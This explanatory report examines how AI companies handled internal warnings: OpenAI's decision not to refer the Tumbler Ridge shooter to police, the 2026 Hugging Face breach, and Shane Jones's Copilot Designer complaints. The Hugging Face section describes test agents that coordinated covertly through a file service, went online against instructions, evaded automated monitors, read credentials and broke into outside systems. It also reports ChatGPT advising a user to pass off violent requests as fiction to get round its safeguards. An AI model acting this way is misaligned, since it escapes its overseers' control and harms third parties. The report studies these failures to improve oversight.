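O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version in a letter to Canadian ministers sixteen days after the attack. O'Leary wrote that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to consider whether the user had broken the rules and whether the police should be told. OpenAI concluded that the user had broken the rules but decided not to tell the police.

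The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), collected in the AI Incident Database, revealed that staff had disagreed about whether to call the police. Van Rootselaar had described the violent scenarios over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed them. The Decoder's summary of the article, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, says that some saw a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. OpenAI said it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) is now investigating the attack.

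After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed. On 10 February she shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then killed five pupils, aged 12 and 13, and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and gave it to the police.

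The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) argued that the detection had worked and that the failure came afterwards. That is a fair description of June, but detection failed in the following months, when someone OpenAI had banned over violent content kept using ChatGPT unrecognised.

OpenAI said in its April 2026 post on community safety that most enforcement, including bans for violence, happens directly between the company and the user. In June 2025, Van Rootselaar was apparently the only person outside OpenAI who learned that it had found something wrong.

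### A credible and imminent risk

The standard for a referral was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A teenager who writes that she wants to attack her school one day may be credible, but she wouldn't meet the standard because the danger isn't imminent. Neither would a man who says he will destroy Toronto tonight with his mind, because his threat isn't credible.

Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the flag. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, OpenAI could have applied its standard correctly in June and still not called the police. In that case, the standard was more at fault than the people applying it.

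O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Planning is narrower than risk, because someone can be dangerous without typing out a plan. Her letter also implies that reviewers used to look for a target, a means and a time, because she presents no longer expecting them as an improvement.

The employees who wanted to call the police may have thought the case met the standard, rather than wanting an exception to it. According to The Next Web, they saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", which is almost the wording of the standard. They may have read the same messages differently from the people who decided against it. Outsiders can't judge which reading was more reasonable until the messages are public.

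### Reasons for and against a referral

Deciding whether to report a violent message is harder than deciding whether to report child sexual abuse material. US law requires companies to report the abuse material when they find it, and software can recognise much of it by matching it against known files. That method can't distinguish a violent threat from a short story.

OpenAI had good reasons to be cautious about calling the police. Someone who describes violent fantasies to a chatbot may be writing a novel, or may be ill and frightened of their own thoughts. An unexpected visit from armed officers can go badly for a confused person, and if users come to expect such visits, some of those who most need help will stop mentioning their thoughts to anyone. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' angry reaction when OpenAI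 disclosed in a long blog post that it might report people who threatened others. Even after the attack, a company spokesperson told The Verge that OpenAI wanted to avoid causing unintended harm by referring users to the police too broadly.

One argument for referring a user to the police is that OpenAI sees only what she types, while the police may be able to check whether she has guns or whether her school has complained about her. The company doesn't need to be sure she is dangerous, because a referral is a request to look further. Some specialists also thought the danger was growing, and one threat-assessment expert told Mother Jones (2026) that more people might be vulnerable to chatbots' influence than the profession had anticipated. This is weak evidence about ordinary users, because such experts mostly see people who have already alarmed somebody.

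O'Leary promised in the letter to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. This suggests that in June 2025, an employee who had won the argument for a referral might still have had to work out whom to call.

### Four real threats in 54 referrals

A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between missed threats and needless police visits. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 flagged accounts, 5 of which belong to people who will attack someone unless they are stopped. If the reviewers report 80% of the real threats and 5% of the other accounts to the police, they report 4 dangerous people and about 50 harmless ones, and miss 1 dangerous person.

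This review finds four of the five, which is an argument for more referrals. The argument for fewer is that about twelve in every thirteen referrals report somebody harmless to the police.

A stricter review might select 40% of the real threats and 0.5% of the rest. It would refer 2 dangerous people and about 5 harmless ones to the police. Compared with the first review, it would spare about 45 people a needless visit but miss 2 more real threats. The first review would therefore lead to about 22 needless visits for each extra threat it found.

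Many people would accept 22 needless visits to stop a school shooting, but the police can't always stop one, even with a warning. If they succeed in one case out of four, they would make about 90 needless visits for each attack prevented. Real threats may also be much rarer than in the example. If there are only 5 in every 100,000 flagged accounts, the looser review would produce about 5,000 referrals with 4 real threats among them, and the police would soon stop taking referrals seriously.

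OpenAI's staff could not settle this by argument alone, because it depends on how many flagged users are dangerous and what the police find when they visit. OpenAI could have referred more cases for a trial period and asked the police about the outcomes. The measurement would have been rough, since the police may not share what they learn and a visit may itself prevent an attack, but it would still have been more informative than a dozen opinions about one user.

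The employees who wanted to call the police also benefit from hindsight. People outside OpenAI know about the user it failed to report, but not about the other unreported users who never hurt anyone. It would be fairer to judge these employees by all the users they have wanted to report. OpenAI could do that, just as it could have checked how often its testers' doubts about new models proved right.

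### Who overruled whom

On 2 September 2026, people who were present at the shooting, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco federal court. The complaints added a new allegation to those in earlier lawsuits, according to Bond's NPR report, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team judged the threat credible and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled it.

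In one complaint, the plaintiffs allege that the decision was made by Lehane "or by someone in his chain of command", with Altman's approval. They allege this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but lack first-hand knowledge of. The plaintiffs evidently didn't know who made the decision. They may still be right, but they will need documents or witnesses to show it.

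Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision or that investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon said the investigations team and the legal department both report to him, and denied that politics or public relations had played any part. Claims Journal (2026) reported this denial alongside the lawsuits' much broader charge that the risk of deaths "never factored into the calculation". That charge is hard to believe as written, because some staff were arguing about that risk.

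| Claim | Where it comes from | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account without a referral | OpenAI's letter to ministers | Established |
| About a dozen staff discussed it, and some urged a call to the police | Wall Street Journal | Reported; OpenAI confirms it considered a call |
| Investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the RCMP | Lawsuits | Alleged |
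| Global affairs overruled them | September complaints | Alleged; Kwon denies that Lehane was involved |
| Altman made or approved the decision | Lawsuits | Alleged; OpenAI disputes the complaints' account |
| Investigations and legal both report to Kwon | Kwon | Company statement |

Kwon's denial deserves some weight because it is specific enough that a single email from Lehane about the case could disprove it. But the statement doesn't say who made the decision. If investigators and lawyers both reported to Kwon in June 2025, a dispute between them would normally have gone to Kwon or to someone Kwon had authorised to settle it.

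That arrangement lets one person hear both sides and decide quickly, but the investigators' case may go no further than an executive who is also responsible for the company's legal risk. Kwon, whom Murati consulted about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, joined OpenAI as its general counsel. That background doesn't show that Kwon put legal risk first, but a company that wanted to reassure its investigators could let them appeal to somebody outside that reporting line. Reviewers are bound by confidentiality rules, and it is uncertain whether whistleblower law would have protected one who called the RCMP anyway.

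British Columbia's government filed its own suit on 21 September, alleging that Altman and other leaders had overruled the safety team. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province based this allegation on what whistleblowers had told the Wall Street Journal, so the suit adds no new witness on this point.

Summaries of that reporting disagree about who made the decision. The Decoder wrote that management decided against calling the police, and The Next Web wrote that leadership overruled the employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, wrote for Fortune that a group of a dozen staff debated the question and "ultimately decided not to". If Fortune's version is right, some members of the group lost an argument with their colleagues rather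 than being overruled by management. Most likely, a manager made the final decision after hearing from a divided staff, since people who urge senior managers to act usually lack the authority to act themselves.

### Looser criteria and promises to Canada

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa in late February. The Logic reported that ministers threatened to use two planned bills on privacy and online harms to legislate if the company did not change its practices. O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting.

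In the letter, OpenAI disclosed that it had already loosened its referral criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a possible risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. OpenAI published these criteria in April 2026, but O'Leary dated the work with experts on them to "several months" before the letter, so it probably preceded the attack.

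OpenAI might have called the RCMP before February if it had applied its looser criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence. The Next Web reported that the company had kept Van Rootselaar's conversations, and O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol it would refer the June account if it found it today. O'Leary also credited "continued learnings", so an earlier version of the protocol might have missed the account as well. Still, a company that decides its old standard missed too many cases has an obvious reason to recheck the accounts it didn't refer under that standard.

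Solomon asked for such a check in March. He wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether the RCMP should see it. Altman told him that reassessments were already under way, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Solomon also asked experts at the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new protocol.

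The published criteria still require an imminent and credible risk. But OpenAI says it would now refer an account whose owner was eight months away from an attack, so it must be interpreting "imminent" more broadly or treating the same signs as more serious. Reviewers need to know which, but the published text doesn't specify.

Besides the contacts with police, O'Leary promised to work with Canada's government on the criteria, direct distressed users to local support and improve detection of returning users. In an April letter, Altman apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". He did not mention that some employees had wanted to call the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

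These promises were voluntary, and in April Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they found. Eby wanted one national threshold for reporting to the police. Geist (2026) argued for starting with transparency by requiring companies to publish their standards for escalating cases and an annual total of the users they report to the authorities. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at safety systems were "the same people who make money from it".

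Geist's order seems right. A government that sets a threshold now would be guessing at the numbers in the example above, while published totals would at least show how many people a standard affects. The totals should also include how many referrals the police found useful. Publishing the criteria in detail could teach a careful user what to leave out, a risk that publishing the totals doesn't carry.

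### What only researchers and engineers could fix

Looser criteria help only when a reviewer sees the right conversations and knows whose they are. Investigators cannot ensure either by themselves.

OpenAI noted in April that a single message can look harmless while a pattern within one long conversation, or across several, suggests danger. A classifier that scores each message separately won't connect a question about ammunition with a complaint about classmates from the week before. Analyzing months of messages together can reveal the connection, but it takes more computing power, requires longer access to private text, and will flag many innocent people. Investigators can tell researchers which combinations worried them. However, attackers are so rare that researchers will have few real examples to train on, and a classifier trained on invented ones may learn to detect what people imagine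 a killer would write.

OpenAI wrote that it had improved how ChatGPT recognises subtle warning signs in long conversations and responds to them. That may help the user, but it doesn't help investigators unless the system also alerts them.

In a motion filed on 7 December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI disputes this, saying that after a string of *safe completions*, answers that help only as far as the model judges safe, she complained about the newer updates and said she would use another AI model. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

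OpenAI had banned her first account in June, so in the autumn she was presumably using the second. The company says it didn't know about that account until after the attack. If both statements are true, the model was responding cautiously to a banned user while no investigator knew she was back. Engineers could send an account for review when the model repeatedly refuses the user's requests about violence. This would also flag many novelists and students, but repeated refusals over months should be a more reliable sign than a single one.

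Her complaint also points to a limit on what one company can do, because a user who dislikes its chatbot's caution can switch to another company, whose staff won't know about the earlier ban.

Two Mother Jones articles in the autumn of 2026 reported conversations in which ChatGPT, rather than refusing, advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fictional, and praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. An investigator who found these faults in the model's behaviour could have banned her again, but only the people who train the model could have stopped it from giving other users similar help.

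To recognise a banned user who returns, a company can compare new accounts with banned ones by, for example, email address, phone number, payment card or device. If it requires a close match, the user may get back in with a new email address and a borrowed phone, but if it accepts a loose one, it may ban the user's brother or everybody on a school network. OpenAI already had such a system, and O'Leary promised to strengthen it and prioritise the highest-risk offenders. That seems sensible, because the company could accept looser matches for people it had banned over violence than for people it had banned over spam. A false match also does less harm if it only sends an account to a reviewer.

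### The cases in court

The lawsuits began in March 2026 with a case in British Columbia's Supreme Court on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived severe head wounds. Families of seven victims sued in California in April. Eby blamed OpenAI for the thirty complaints filed in September, saying the company had walked away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026).

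OpenAI first tried to move the California cases to Canada. In dozens of motions reported on 18 September, it argued that British Columbia's courts were best placed to assess the shooting because it involved the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools. It also said that the witnesses and records were there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). That is true for the shooting, but presumably much less so for the decision not to call the police. The argument became more awkward three days later, when the province itself sued in California.

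The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call would have given the police eight months to look into Van Rootselaar, but the province is right to say only "could", because nobody can know what they would have found or whether the law would have let them act on it.

In the December motion, OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It contrasted itself with a psychotherapist, who can have a special duty when a patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person". A therapist is trained to assess patients and sees them one at a time, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and mostly learns about them through a classifier. That difference matters less for this user, because about a dozen employees had discussed her conversations. OpenAI can say without contradiction that it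 would refer her to the police today and that no law required it to do so in 2025.

If a ruling against the company established that reading a threat creates a duty to report it, other cautious companies might report nearly everything their reviewers see, which would send the police to many harmless people. Less scrupulous companies might stop looking for threats. A court or legislature could make that less likely by requiring companies to look for threats as well as act on the ones they find.

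Much of the evidence has been secret. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). OpenAI and Altman also asked the court to keep the conversations sealed, citing the police investigation, a US law on stored communications and British Columbia's privacy rules. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three grounds, noting that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

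Corley ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints and most of their briefs publicly on 8 December, leaving out instructions for making weapons and the names of third parties. The two sides still have to negotiate over the complete logs, which should help outsiders judge whether the conversations of June 2025 looked like planning. The plaintiffs will need OpenAI's internal messages or sworn testimony from the people involved to establish who at the company decided not to call the police.

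## The Hugging Face incident: an early observation that did not reach the people in charge

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About six weeks earlier, an OpenAI team had noticed cases of forbidden internet access and a model exchanging messages with other models. The leaders who handled the first serious breakdown didn't know what their colleagues had already seen, whereas in the Tumbler Ridge case, staff argued for calling the police and were overruled.

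Nearly everything known about the warnings comes from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August, a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both describe the models' behaviour in detail but include little about the staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contained essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees, so readers have to guess the reasons for their decisions.

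### What each group knew

The models were running as agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks on their own. OpenAI had cut many of them off from the internet and from one another. In May, some of them began leaving notes for each other on an internal file service that they used to install software. In an early note, on 12 May, an agent asked for a missing file. By 26 May, agents were also using the service to get online, and around then an internal team saw both the notes and the internet access.

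OpenAI has not disclosed which team this was, whom it told or what it did next. Training continued, although the people running it could presumably have paused it. If the team was part of that group, it had both the information and the means to act.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. The on-call responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using the file service as a message board and to move through the network. They advised that the run did not have to stop.

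The word "advised" suggests that the decision was someone else's to make, perhaps the researchers running the test. But those researchers may not have known a decision was needed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded from the technical report that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert them to what the agents were doing.

The agents' activity then overloaded the file service, which went down late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

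An outside supplier therefore had a specific warning within about a day. But the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", OpenAI wrote. The May observation may have had to pass through many people to get from a research team to these leaders. It is harder to explain why they didn't know about the June finding, which on-call responders had made only eight days earlier, apparently in the same part of the company. Perhaps the responders had recorded it as normal for a hacking test and closed the case.

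The July leaders had the means to stop the tests. The tests resumed only on 7 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service. The rebuild also wiped the message board, although OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage. Agents were online again by another route early on 8 July, and they had a new message board later that day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. On 19 July the monitoring tool raised another alert, and responders began stopping the tests that evening. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's site. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation, so for a few days each company may have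 had only part of the explanation.

| Date | Days from the first break-in, 11 July | Who held the information | What it seems to have looked like to them | What happened to the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 46 before | An unnamed internal team | Unknown, perhaps a research oddity | Training continued |
| 27 June | 14 before | On-call responders | Tolerable behaviour in a hacking test | The test continued |
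| 5–6 July | 5 to 6 before | Incident leaders, who did not know about the messages | A security fault | Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | 6 after | Hugging Face, and the OpenAI staff who contacted it | Another company's security breach | Tests continued |
| 19–20 July | 8 to 9 after | OpenAI's responders, then both companies | A security incident | OpenAI stopped the tests |

### Oddity, fault or safety incident

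How staff classified the behaviour affected who heard about it and when they considered it resolved. A researcher who sees the notes passed between agents as a quirk of training may correct the task and carry on. A security engineer who sees a break-in fixes the vulnerability, changes the passwords and restores the service. Someone who considers it a safety incident has to ask why the models did it and whether they would do it again, and so has a reason to delay the restart until those questions are answered.

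OpenAI's response on 5 and 6 July was quick and competent by the standards of ordinary security work. But OpenAI repaired the file service without changing the models. The model that later did most of the damage had been in training while the message board and internet access were available. Its agents found another way out within about a day of the restart.

The delay since May had probably made matters worse. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to this model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during training. Training also rewarded some agents for exploiting their environment. A few weeks' delay can do more harm when a model is still in training than when it is finished, because further training may reinforce the behaviour that somebody has noticed. OpenAI's data don't show how much of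 the increase an earlier pause would have prevented.

OpenAI's written policy gave the team that noticed the behaviour a formal way to report it. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with procedures for assessing possible incidents, judging their severity and notifying the right teams. It lists "employee escalation" among the ways an incident may come to light.

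OpenAI also had a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. If a company's models break into its own systems, both plans could apply, and the one staff use first will influence whom they call. On 5 July, OpenAI staff opened a security incident. The company acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first saw even the attack on Hugging Face as mainly a security issue.

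The framework may also have made the safety response plan seem meant for larger incidents. The risks the framework defines include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The plan covers much smaller incidents, but an employee who had just watched one agent ask another for a file might not have thought of it.

The right remedy depends on why the May observation did not reach the people in charge. The team may have thought it was not worth reporting, in which case it needed a list of behaviours that staff must always report. It may have told only other researchers because it knew nobody in security. Or it may have reported everything properly to someone who dismissed it, in which case it needed a way to appeal, and a better list would not have helped.

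### How much was clear at the time

Arguably, the warnings look clear only in hindsight. ExploitGym's tasks require models to break into software, so a responder would expect strange activity. The note about a missing file was harmless. The concern could get lost without anyone concealing anything, because each group could think it was looking at a small problem it understood.

Staff were also used to models escaping. An anonymous employee told TIME that models had "broken out of sandboxes before" (sandboxes are isolated test environments) and that staff always tried to patch the gaps, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Staff who have seen several harmless escapes will find the next one less alarming. People who now know about the Hugging Face incident can also pick out the alerts that pointed to it and forget those that turned out not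 to matter.

None of the roughly 1,200 agents raised the alarm either, and investigators found that only a handful had considered alerting OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

This excuses OpenAI for not predicting the attack, but it is a weaker excuse for letting the tests continue. OpenAI had itself required the agents to stay offline, and it could know they were online without foreseeing a break-in at another company. By 5 July responders had also found a break-in at administrator level, which is hard to mistake for a quirk. The agents were not hiding especially well from people, either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that the agents put less effort into avoiding humans than into evading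 automated checks.

On the same day, OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and in the post that they "should have". OpenAI admitted a mistake only in the post. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Forlini and The Next Web all quoted the milder "could have". The Next Web's headline goes further than either statement, because OpenAI did not write that an earlier response would have prevented the attack.

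A repair in May could have failed as the July repair did, since the agents kept finding new routes. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. The tests had already stopped, people in at least two parts of the company had seen the messages, and the attack was still four days away. Keeping ExploitGym off for another week would have meant losing some research time, but no customer was waiting for the model that did most of the damage, because it was never meant for release.

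### Workload and launch pressure

The testing conditions would have made the connection easy to miss. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, The Decoder reported. The tests moved so fast and produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. The tests also ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

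OpenAI has confirmed part of this. It already used *chain-of-thought monitors*, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the evaluations behind this incident.

Mark Chen had made a similar point about pace in the July memo on merging the safety teams into research. These are accounts of general haste, and nobody in them claims that a manager kept ExploitGym running to meet a launch date.

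OpenAI did not attribute the missed warnings to workload or deadlines in either of its August accounts. It responded to worries about pace by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moving staff to security, safety and alignment. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. The company described the result as "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

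That is a substantial response, because OpenAI gave up time it could have spent competing. But it doesn't show whether the on-call staff on 27 June felt free to interrupt somebody else's experiment. By the day before the Hugging Face incident became public, OpenAI had halted another internal deployment because it had escaped its sandbox, according to a company statement cited by The Decoder. So at least some staff had the authority to stop a deployment after an escape, but it's unclear whether the on-call responders did.

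### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

In the technical report's section on incident response, OpenAI promised to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intended, to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure has four parts:

- **Triggers:** a framework that defines which behaviours staff must escalate and how they should respond at each level of severity. The examples include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.
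- **A route:** a protocol for sorting and passing on both automated alerts and employees' own observations.
- **Ownership:** a more specific list of the teams that must take part, including security and safety staff.
- **Decision rights:** clear authority to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, coordinate warnings to affected outsiders and approve a restart.

The triggers would have covered what the team saw in May, so the team would not have had to guess whether a few notes between agents were important. OpenAI listed these measures under "Changes made", but described most of them as things it was developing or that the protocol "will" do.

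The alerts were further along. OpenAI has connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system that alerts security and research staff, and it aims to reach them within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

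Paging these teams together deals fairly directly with what went wrong on 5 July. A security engineer may recognise a break-in without knowing that agents have been leaving each other notes, and a researcher on the same call can tell her, even if the two have never met or work in different buildings. But if several teams get the same page, each may assume that another will stop the run, so it must also be clear who decides whether to stop it.

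When nobody is sure whether a run should be stopped, the 30-minute rule requires someone to make the case for letting it continue, whereas previously it could continue until someone made the case for stopping it. Suppose the monitors send ten severe alerts a week and nine are false. If responders can clear six of the nine in time, they will pause three harmless runs to catch one real problem. Most people would accept that after July. With a hundred false alerts a week, researchers would start asking for a less sensitive monitor.

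A deadline might not have stopped the run on 27 June, because the responders accepted that the alert was real, traced it correctly and still judged that the test could continue. A responder who reaches the same judgement today might record a correct alert as a "false positive", much as reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct flags about training environments. The rule will work only if staff treat unauthorised coordination as serious even when the test is about hacking.

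It could have helped more on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A pause by 13:00 would have come before they read them. But the alert came from a cybersecurity tool, and responders linked it to ExploitGym only later, so at 13:00 they might not have known which runs to pause.

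The authority to decide whether tests restart would have been most useful on 7 July. Whoever allowed the tests to resume could see that the file service was working again, but they would not have learned about the messages just by having that authority. A sensible rule would require the person approving a restart to ask the research teams and the last few on-call shifts whether they had seen anything similar.

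OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff had noticed the agents' behaviour in May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and in June, two weeks before it. Faster detection is valuable, but here staff had detected the problem in good time and the company did not use what they knew.

### After August

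OpenAI has since added more ways to stop its models. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads (OpenAI's *Safety* news page). On 18 November it described its wider safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and staff can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of giving the instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

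An automatic stop would have been especially useful in May because it works without anyone recognising the problem and telling the right person. But the monitoring still has to detect a route to the internet that the agents may have only just found. The 35-second stop would have made no difference on 27 June, when staff saw no need to stop anything.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Its guidelines also cover investigations of misalignment incidents. If the documentation had to list unexplained behaviour, a team that noticed something odd would know where to record it, and the people who wanted to continue the run would have to read it.

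In August OpenAI was still reviewing the processes and working practices that had shaped its response to the early signals. No findings from that review appear to be public. The review is separate from the company's search through its models' past activity, which had led OpenAI to notify dozens of outside parties by late September, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents had also sent training and evaluation data to outside services. This happened before the new safeguards were in place, so the disclosure does not show whether the reforms work, but it does show that the behaviour went beyond one message board and one victim.

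The closest thing to a test so far is the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra that September, but the researchers had evaluation scores to support their concerns. A harder test would be an ambiguous alert at three in the morning about an experiment a colleague badly needs, and no such case appears to be public.

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour for six days, but this outside investigation was not designed to find out why staff missed the warnings. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, the researchers could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Forlini gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July. Both periods exclude the May observation. Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI for inviting the researchers, but objected that the company had chosen both the investigators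 and what they could see.

Public authorities may learn more. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web pointed out that this duty applies only once a model is on the market, and the main model in this incident never was. In the United States, fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August. Internal messages from late May could show whether the team that first noticed the agents tried to warn anyone.

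## Written channels for staff concerns, and the law behind them

Outsiders don't know whether the OpenAI team that noticed the agents in May 2026 filed a report. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, filed several reports in the winter of 2023–24 and publicly described what happened to them. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have published written policies for raising concerns, and California and Illinois have passed laws that protect some AI employees who report dangers.

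### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Copilot Designer is a Microsoft tool that uses OpenAI's DALL·E 3 model to make pictures from written descriptions. On 1 December 2023, Jones told his managers that he had found a way round some of the model's guardrails against harmful images. They told him to report it to Microsoft's security incident system as well. In a reply the same day, which GeekWire printed, a responder explained that the team watched for threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, and that the problem affected neither. The responder told Jones that he could send feedback through OpenAI's website and that the case was being closed.

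Jones wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and got no reply. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's directors to suspend DALL·E 3. He told his managers about the post, and his own manager soon replied that Microsoft's legal department wanted it deleted at once and would explain why by email. Jones deleted the post but says he never received the explanation.

On 30 January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington's state attorney general. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, and to a committee of Microsoft's board. By then he was also complaining about images Copilot Designer produced when nobody was trying to misuse it. In the letter to the board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), he offered an archive of more than 200 worrying images. The prompt "car accident" alone had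 produced an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool, or at least to warn users and stop rating the app as suitable for everyone.

Microsoft replied in January that it had investigated his report and that his techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products. It added that a senior product leader had passed the report to OpenAI, which said it had investigated immediately and reached the same conclusion about its own systems. These replies addressed the December report but not the later complaint, which involved prompts such as "car accident" that don't attempt to bypass the filters. In March, O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that Microsoft thanked Jones for his testing and repeated that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels",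 which he had by then been using for three months.

The security responder closed the case after suggesting only a report to OpenAI. That suggestion was reasonable, since the fault was in OpenAI's model, but Microsoft could probably also have fixed many of the problems with its own filters, without waiting for OpenAI to retrain the model. Jones told O'Brien that people who made images through ChatGPT did not get the same harmful results, because OpenAI had put different safeguards around the model. When a fault lies in a supplier's model, the report needs to reach both the supplier and the team that runs the product.

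Jones also described what happened to reports sent to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Its email address forwarded to five employees. He received no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader of Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team. This is one engineer's account, but it would explain why nothing changed when he repeatedly reported the same faults. Microsoft had a well-developed system for reporting security threats, but the person who handled his first report there closed it because it didn't describe a security threat.

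### What the companies promise in writing

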